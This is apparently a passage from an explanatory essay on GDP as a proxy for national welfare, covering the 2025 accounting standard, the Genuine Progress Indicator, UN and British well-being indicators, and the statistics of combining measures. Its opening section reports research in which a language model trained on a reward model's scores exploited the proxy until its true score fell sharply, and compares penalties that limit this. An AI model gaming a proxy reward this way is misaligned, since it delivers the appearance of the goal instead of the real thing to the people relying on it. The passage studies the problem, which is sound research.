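| Answers (n) | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.71 | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.9 | Gain with independent normal errors, r = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
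| 10 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| 32 | none | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| 100 | none | none | 2.26 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee is strongest at about 10 answers and disappears before 60. Selection may well still help with more answers, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees it.

In practice, the chi-squared penalty was only slightly better than the KL penalty for language models, and using either one mattered far more than the choice between them. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model on a small reward model's scores and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true ones. The starting model's answers had a true score of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training with no penalty. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. These are medians of five runs, and the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

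The choice of what to penalise mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Slightly smaller doses were a minor change in the program's decisions, but over time they pushed patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the decisions did not improve on the starting program's true score of about −72,600. When Laidlaw and colleagues also penalised changes in the situations the program and its patients ended up in, the score rose to −47,600, close to the −43,400 they achieved by training on the goal itself.

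## Proposals to correct, replace or supplement GDP

In the diabetes simulation, the researchers could train on the goal itself because they had written it down. Nobody has a formula for national welfare that everyone accepts, so critics of GDP have to work on the proxy. Some want to correct the national accounts, which removes particular errors from the gap between GDP and welfare. Some want to replace GDP with a single adjusted number, which can remove more of those errors, but the adjustments have errors of their own. Others want to publish more indicators beside GDP, which leaves the gap as it is but provides evidence about its size.

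### What the 2025 accounting standard corrects

Countries calculate GDP by an international standard, the System of National Accounts. The UN's Economic and Social Council adopted a new edition without a vote in June 2025, in the resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). The target for putting it fully into effect is 2030, though nobody can force a country to follow it.

The recommendations behind the new edition come from the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2023), a committee of international organisations. Its main recommendation on growth is that countries should publish net domestic product alongside GDP, and that the net figure is the better measure in principle:

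NDP = GDP − depreciation − depletion

Depreciation is the wear on buildings, machines and assets such as software. Depletion is the value of the natural resources that a country uses up. De Haan, Ribarsky and colleagues quote the argument that depreciation should be subtracted because wear reduces the value of things that already exist, so replacing what has worn out doesn't make a country richer. The same argument applies to an oil field. Under the previous edition, from 2008, accountants recorded the field's depletion on the balance sheet but not as a cost of producing oil. Under the new edition they record it as a production cost, which lowers NDP but doesn't change GDP.

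To price the oil, accountants estimate its rent, which is its sale price minus the full cost of extracting it. Suppose a field will yield a rent of $10 billion a year for another 20 years. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so at a discount rate of 4% the whole field is worth $136 billion. Spread over 20 years, that is about $6.8 billion a year, which accountants deduct from this year's output. At a discount rate of 2% the deduction would be $8.2 billion, and at 8% it would be $4.9 billion. The working group promises guidance on the rate, and recommends averaging rents over many years so that a jump in the oil price doesn't distort the result. GDP makes no deduction, and even a rough one is probably better than none.

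This correction can change how countries rank, because depletion is large in some and close to zero in others. The *Background document to the report of the Intersecretariat Working Group* (2024) predicts a significant effect on NDP where mining and drilling make up much of the economy. Qatar would probably move closer to its rank by consumption.

NDP would still overstate the income of Irish residents. In the earlier example of the subsidiary that sells phones, the sales added €60 million to GDP, while Irish residents received €5.5 million. Subtracting €30 million of depreciation on the patents leaves €30 million added to NDP, most of which is profit for the foreign parent. Subtracting that profit as well leaves the €5.5 million that residents received. With both subtractions, the national total becomes net national income, which countries can already calculate but news reports seldom mention.

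### What it adds to GDP and what it still leaves out

The new edition also changes GDP itself, and some of the changes have little to do with welfare. Businesses' spending on data and on marketing assets, such as brands, will count as investment. A tobacco company's spending on building up a brand will therefore be final spending, so Robert Kennedy, who was mistaken to put cigarette advertising on his list in 1968, would be partly right under the new rules.

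Government services will also look larger. The cost at which accountants value them will now include a return on the capital that the government has tied up in them. The $500 million prison in the earlier example added $60 million a year to GDP. With a return of 3%, it would add about another $15 million in its first year. A school at the same price would get the same increase, so the change does nothing to separate useful buildings from useless ones. (City parks and historical monuments are exempt, for practical reasons.)

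The working group would still leave much of what GDP omits out of the main accounts. It puts ecosystems, human capital and social capital outside the assets those accounts cover, and unpaid housework in separate accounts that countries can choose to compile. Birds and marshes killed by another oil spill like Deepwater Horizon would still have no price in the main accounts. One real improvement is the recommendation that countries publish household income and wealth for each tenth of the population, which would supply some of what Kuznets found missing in 1934.

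National accountants don't claim to have measured welfare. The United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter for the new edition, explains how the accounts can help but does not propose one overall indicator.

### The Genuine Progress Indicator

Other economists have proposed alternatives to GDP. Nordhaus and Tobin produced an early experimental measure in 1972. Herman Daly and John Cobb's Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare, which Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari also mention, took account of the distribution of income and the depletion of nature. The American think tank Redefining Progress first published a descendant of that index, the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI), in 1995.

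The GPI starts from household consumption and reduces it if income has become more unequal since some base year. It then adds the value of useful things that nobody buys, such as housework and volunteering, and subtracts the costs of crime, commuting, pollution and lost natural resources. The following simplified version uses invented figures for a country whose GDP doubles:

| | 1980 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
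| GDP, for comparison | 100 | 200 |
| Household consumption | 60 | 120 |
| Adjustment for inequality | 0 | −20 |
| Housework and volunteering | +30 | +36 |
| Services of roads and household appliances | +4 | +8 |
| Crime, commuting and car accidents | −8 | −16 |
| Pollution of air and water | −6 | −8 |
| Oil, gas and coal used up | −10 | −33 |
| Climate damage | −5 | −25 |
| GPI | 65 | 62 |

The GPI adjusts for inequality by dividing consumption by an index. In 2020 the index is 20% above its base, so consumption of 120 becomes 120/1.2 = 100, which gives the adjustment of −20.

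The GPI starts from household consumption, which removes some of GDP's errors. It counts nothing for a public prison, however much the prison costs, and it subtracts the costs of crime separately. This is close to the method that gave the right answer in the earlier example of two countries with and without criminals. But the GPI also leaves out nearly everything else that governments provide, including most public schooling and most government spending on health.

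Actual estimates show the same divergence as the table. In 2013 Ida Kubiszewski and colleagues combined GPI estimates for 17 countries that together have just over half of the world's people. GDP per head kept growing throughout the study period, 1950 to 2003, but GPI per head peaked in 1978 and then declined slightly. Supporters of the GPI take this as evidence that growth beyond a certain point stops making people better off.

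### How two assumptions can produce the decline

In the invented country, the decline from 65 to 62 comes entirely from the last two deductions. The country burns the same amount of fuel and emits the same amount of carbon dioxide every year.

The deduction for fuel rises because the calculation prices each barrel at the cost of replacing it with renewable energy, and assumes that this cost grows by 3% a year. Several versions of the GPI and its predecessor used that assumption. Over 40 years, the assumed growth more than triples the deduction, from 10 to 33, even though the country does nothing differently. But the price of solar power has fallen enormously. If the replacement cost had stayed the same, the GPI in 2020 would be 85, a rise of 31%.

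The charge for climate damage rises because the calculation adds up the emissions of past years. It deducts 0.5 for each year's emissions since 1970, and deducts it again in every later year. Repeating the charge is reasonable if the 0.5 covers only the harm those emissions do in a single year. A marsh drained in 1970, for example, would have protected the coast from floods in every year since, so the yearly loss belongs in every year's accounts. But if the 0.5 already includes all the harm that a year's emissions will ever do, repeating the charge counts the same harm more than once. With a single charge for each year's emissions and a constant replacement cost, the GPI would rise from 69.5 to 109.5, or by 58%.

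The economist Eric Neumayer made both objections in 2000 and argued that the widening gap between such indices and output might come from these methods rather than the economy. A constant error in the GPI would not change its trend, but these errors grow over time, so they can create a false trend.

Critics also call the GPI's weights arbitrary, because someone has to decide what an hour of housework is worth and how much a rise in inequality should lower the consumption figure. Its defenders reasonably reply that leaving something out is also a choice of weight. GDP values an hour of housework at zero, which hardly anyone thinks is right. This justifies counting housework at some value, but it can't show that the GPI tracks welfare more closely than GDP does.

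The GPI's total may be no closer to welfare than GDP is, if Jones and Klenow are right that welfare has grown faster than income since the 1980s. Their measure counts longer lives as a gain, which the GPI does not do directly, but it does not deduct damage to nature. Both adjustments are careful, yet theirs implies that GDP understated progress and the GPI implies that GDP greatly overstated it. Anyone who replaces GDP with a single adjusted number has to choose between them, and that choice affects the result more than any refinement of either measure.

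### Thirty-one indicators from the United Nations

A commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, which reported to the French government in 2009, preferred several numbers to one. It recommended moving the emphasis of official statistics from production to people's well-being, and measuring present well-being separately from whether it can last. It pointed out that a meter that added a car's speed to the petrol left in the tank would not help the driver. The GPI similarly combines present well-being with sustainability when it subtracts the value of the oil used up from the value of this year's consumption.

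Stiglitz later joined a UN expert group with a similar task. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), published on 7 May, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators in four components:

| Component | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in armed conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household disposable income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness |
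| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Environmental assets, trust in other people |

The group wants the indicators to complement GDP. Nearly half of them come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015, so many countries already collect the data. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics. But several indicators are two to four years out of date when they are published, whereas GDP comes out every quarter.

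The group also wanted one or a few headline numbers to summarise the dashboard, but its members could not agree on any. They described two options. The first is household income adjusted for inequality, which raises a country's figure if it is more equal than the world's median country was in some base year and lowers it if it is less equal. The second also lowers the figure when health, the environment or something else falls short of a benchmark. Existing research gives some idea of how to weight health, based on how much income people would give up for a longer life, but nobody has yet worked out the weights for most of the rest.

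Even the simpler version requires choosing how much weight to give inequality, and that choice can reverse a ranking. Inequality is often measured by the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has everything. Suppose country A has an average income of $40,000 and a Gini index of 0.41, and country B has $36,000 and 0.30. One way to adjust their incomes is to multiply each by (1 − Gini)/(1 − 0.35), where 0.35 is the reference level. A's adjusted income is then $36,300 and B's is $38,800. With the same data, someone who minds inequality less might multiply by the square root of that fraction, which gives A $38,100 and B $37,400 and puts A ahead again.

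### Governments divided over a headline number

UN members began discussing the proposal the day it came out, in talks led by Spain and Guyana. In July, Spain invited written contributions, and more than 160 arrived. The resulting paper, sent to governments on 4 September, records broad support for a limited set of comparable indicators that each country can adapt. Opinion remained divided on whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single composite index (United Nations, 2026).

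The talks resumed in November, led by Spain and Malaysia. The roadmap starts with thematic discussions and leads to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. United Nations University reports that the expert group wants a UN scientific committee to start developing headline measures in 2027, so a successor to GDP's single number is at least a few years away.

Researchers are as divided as governments. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed the reactions to the expert group's report and found wide agreement that GDP isn't enough, but little agreement on what should come next. Some commentators think that only a single number can compete with GDP for attention. Others think that combining poverty, inequality and health in one figure defeats the purpose. *Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed a single headline measure in March.

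### What averaging several measures can achieve

There is a good statistical argument for combining measures. Consider again the 100 options whose goal values have a variance of 1. Choosing by one measure with an error variance of 1 gave a winner with an expected goal value of 1.77, compared with 2.51 for a perfect measure. Now suppose we have k such measures, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The error of their average has a variance of

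(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

With four measures and independent errors, the error variance is 0.25, and the winner's expected goal value rises to 2.51/√1.25, or about 2.24. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the error variance is 0.625, and the winner's expected goal value is only about 1.97.

| Measures averaged | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
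| 2 | 2.05 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 2.01 |
| 31 | 2.47 | 2.04 |
| No limit | 2.51 | 2.05 |

Averaging several measures reduces the errors specific to each one, but not the errors they share. Many measures with correlated errors may therefore be no more accurate together than two with independent errors. Measures of national welfare probably share much of their error, because many rely on the same surveys and population counts, and a country with a weak statistical office may get all of them wrong in the same direction. For improving on GDP, one new indicator with unrelated errors is therefore more useful than ten that resemble the existing ones.

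Adding a second measure can make the choice worse. If its error variance is 9, a plain average of the two measures has an error variance of 2.5, and the winner's expected value falls from 1.77 to 1.34. Weighting the measures in inverse proportion to their error variances, here 90% and 10%, instead raises the expected value slightly, from 1.77 to 1.82. But this requires knowing how large the errors are. Developers of AI systems can estimate them using held-out questions. Welfare has no known true values to check against, so people who build composites often use equal weights.

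Deriving the weights from the data doesn't solve this. Principal components analysis, a common technique, gives the most weight to whatever the measures share, which may be an error. For example, suppose there are four measures, each with an error variance of 1, and three are the same measure under different names. The best method gives those three a combined weight of one half, and the winner's expected value is then 2.05. Equal weights for all four reduce it to 1.97, and principal components analysis, which gives the three copies 82% of the weight, reduces it to 1.92. The expert group warns that such methods can simply reproduce the information in the data and hide the value judgements behind it.

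### Why a composite has a gap of its own

The measures discussed so far all measure the same goal imperfectly. The components of an index like the UN's Human Development Index measure different things, such as health and income, so the index would need weights even if the data were perfect.

Suppose welfare depends on health and income, and that health really matters twice as much. A composite gives them equal weight. If the two vary by the same amount and are unrelated, the composite's correlation with welfare is

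(2 × 1 + 1 × 1)/(√5 × √2) = 0.95

The square of that correlation is 0.90, so even with no measurement error, a tenth of the variation in the composite comes from the gap between it and what it is meant to measure, and better surveys wouldn't reduce that share.

Richer countries are usually healthier, which makes the weights less important. If health and income have a correlation of 0.8, the composite's correlation with welfare rises to 0.99 and the gap's share falls to about 1%. The weights matter most in comparisons between countries at a similar level, where one may be healthier and the other richer.

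The UN's best-known composite, the Human Development Index, gives equal weight to health, education and income. The expert group calls equal weighting easy to explain but "essentially arbitrary". It sees more promise in weights that reflect what people want. Researchers can estimate these by asking people to choose between, say, a higher income and a longer life, or by studying which conditions go with higher life satisfaction. But people's answers depend on how researchers ask the question, and different people want different things.

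Officials could also see from a fixed formula which component is easiest to raise. One of the UN's indicators is the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of a road that is usable all year. A government could improve it by building roads that pass many villages but do not lead anywhere the villagers want to go. That would be another case of the causal form of Goodhart's law, and averaging independent errors does not protect against it.

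### Who does the weighting on a dashboard

A dashboard avoids the arbitrary formula by leaving out the total, but anyone who uses it to make a decision still has to supply the weights. Suppose a minister can pay for either a programme that makes two in a hundred people less lonely or one that makes city air slightly cleaner. Either choice implies a rate of exchange between loneliness and clean air. With a composite, people can read that rate in the formula and object to it, whereas a minister using a dashboard never has to state it.

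With some indicators, readers must even decide for themselves whether a rise is good or bad. The UN's list includes the share of time people spend on unpaid housework and care. David and Charles Goodhart, who want families to be able to look after their own children, might welcome a rise, but someone who thinks women already do too much of this work would want a fall.

Readers can also choose which indicators to mention. Suppose nothing in a country has changed and the 31 indicators have independent random errors. The most improved indicator will still appear to have risen by about two standard deviations of its noise, just as the luckiest of 31 Chinese provinces would. The government can announce that indicator and the opposition the one that appears to have fallen most, and both will be quoting official figures accurately. To guard against this, people would need to name the indicators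 they care about before the figures come out.

Bizikova points to a more ordinary risk, that a dashboard with too many indicators may be of use only to a few specialists.

### Britain's 59 measures and the price of a point of satisfaction

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which also compiles British GDP, publishes 59 measures of national well-being every year and seven headline measures every quarter. *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026), published in September, shows that GDP per head and the share of energy from low-carbon sources had risen. Fewer people reported low life satisfaction than five years earlier, during the pandemic. Trust in the government remained at about one person in four, self-reported health had worsened, and the share of young people neither working nor studying had grown. Whether Britain is doing better depends on which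 of these measures a reader cares about, and the ONS concludes only that progress has been inconsistent.

The British Treasury has gone further and put a monetary value on life satisfaction for use in spending decisions. Its *Green Book* sets out how departments should compare the costs and benefits of their proposals. Since 2021, supplementary guidance has let them count gains in life satisfaction as a benefit. The Treasury recommends valuing a one-point gain for one person for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a programme against loneliness raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.3 points for a year, the department can count a benefit of £3.9 million against the programme's cost.

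This is a composite with a single, visible weight. It also makes well-being programmes subject to the optimizer's curse. Suppose that the average programme raises satisfaction by 0.1 points, that the programme against loneliness had the best result among many small trials, and that the noise in the trials is as large as the real differences between programmes. We should then expect a gain of 0.2 points, worth £2.6 million, instead of the 0.3 points measured in the trial. A department that planned to spend £3 million because of the trial would spend more than the expected benefit is worth.

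It is hard to tell how much difference any of this has made. The pandemic changed the measures by leading the ONS to pay more attention to unpaid care and the gender pay gap, but there is little evidence that the measures have affected which projects get money. Britain doesn't seem unusual in this. Bizikova and colleagues, who work with governments on such indicators, find that statistical offices can compile much of the data, but that it is harder to get the measures used in investment decisions and budgets.
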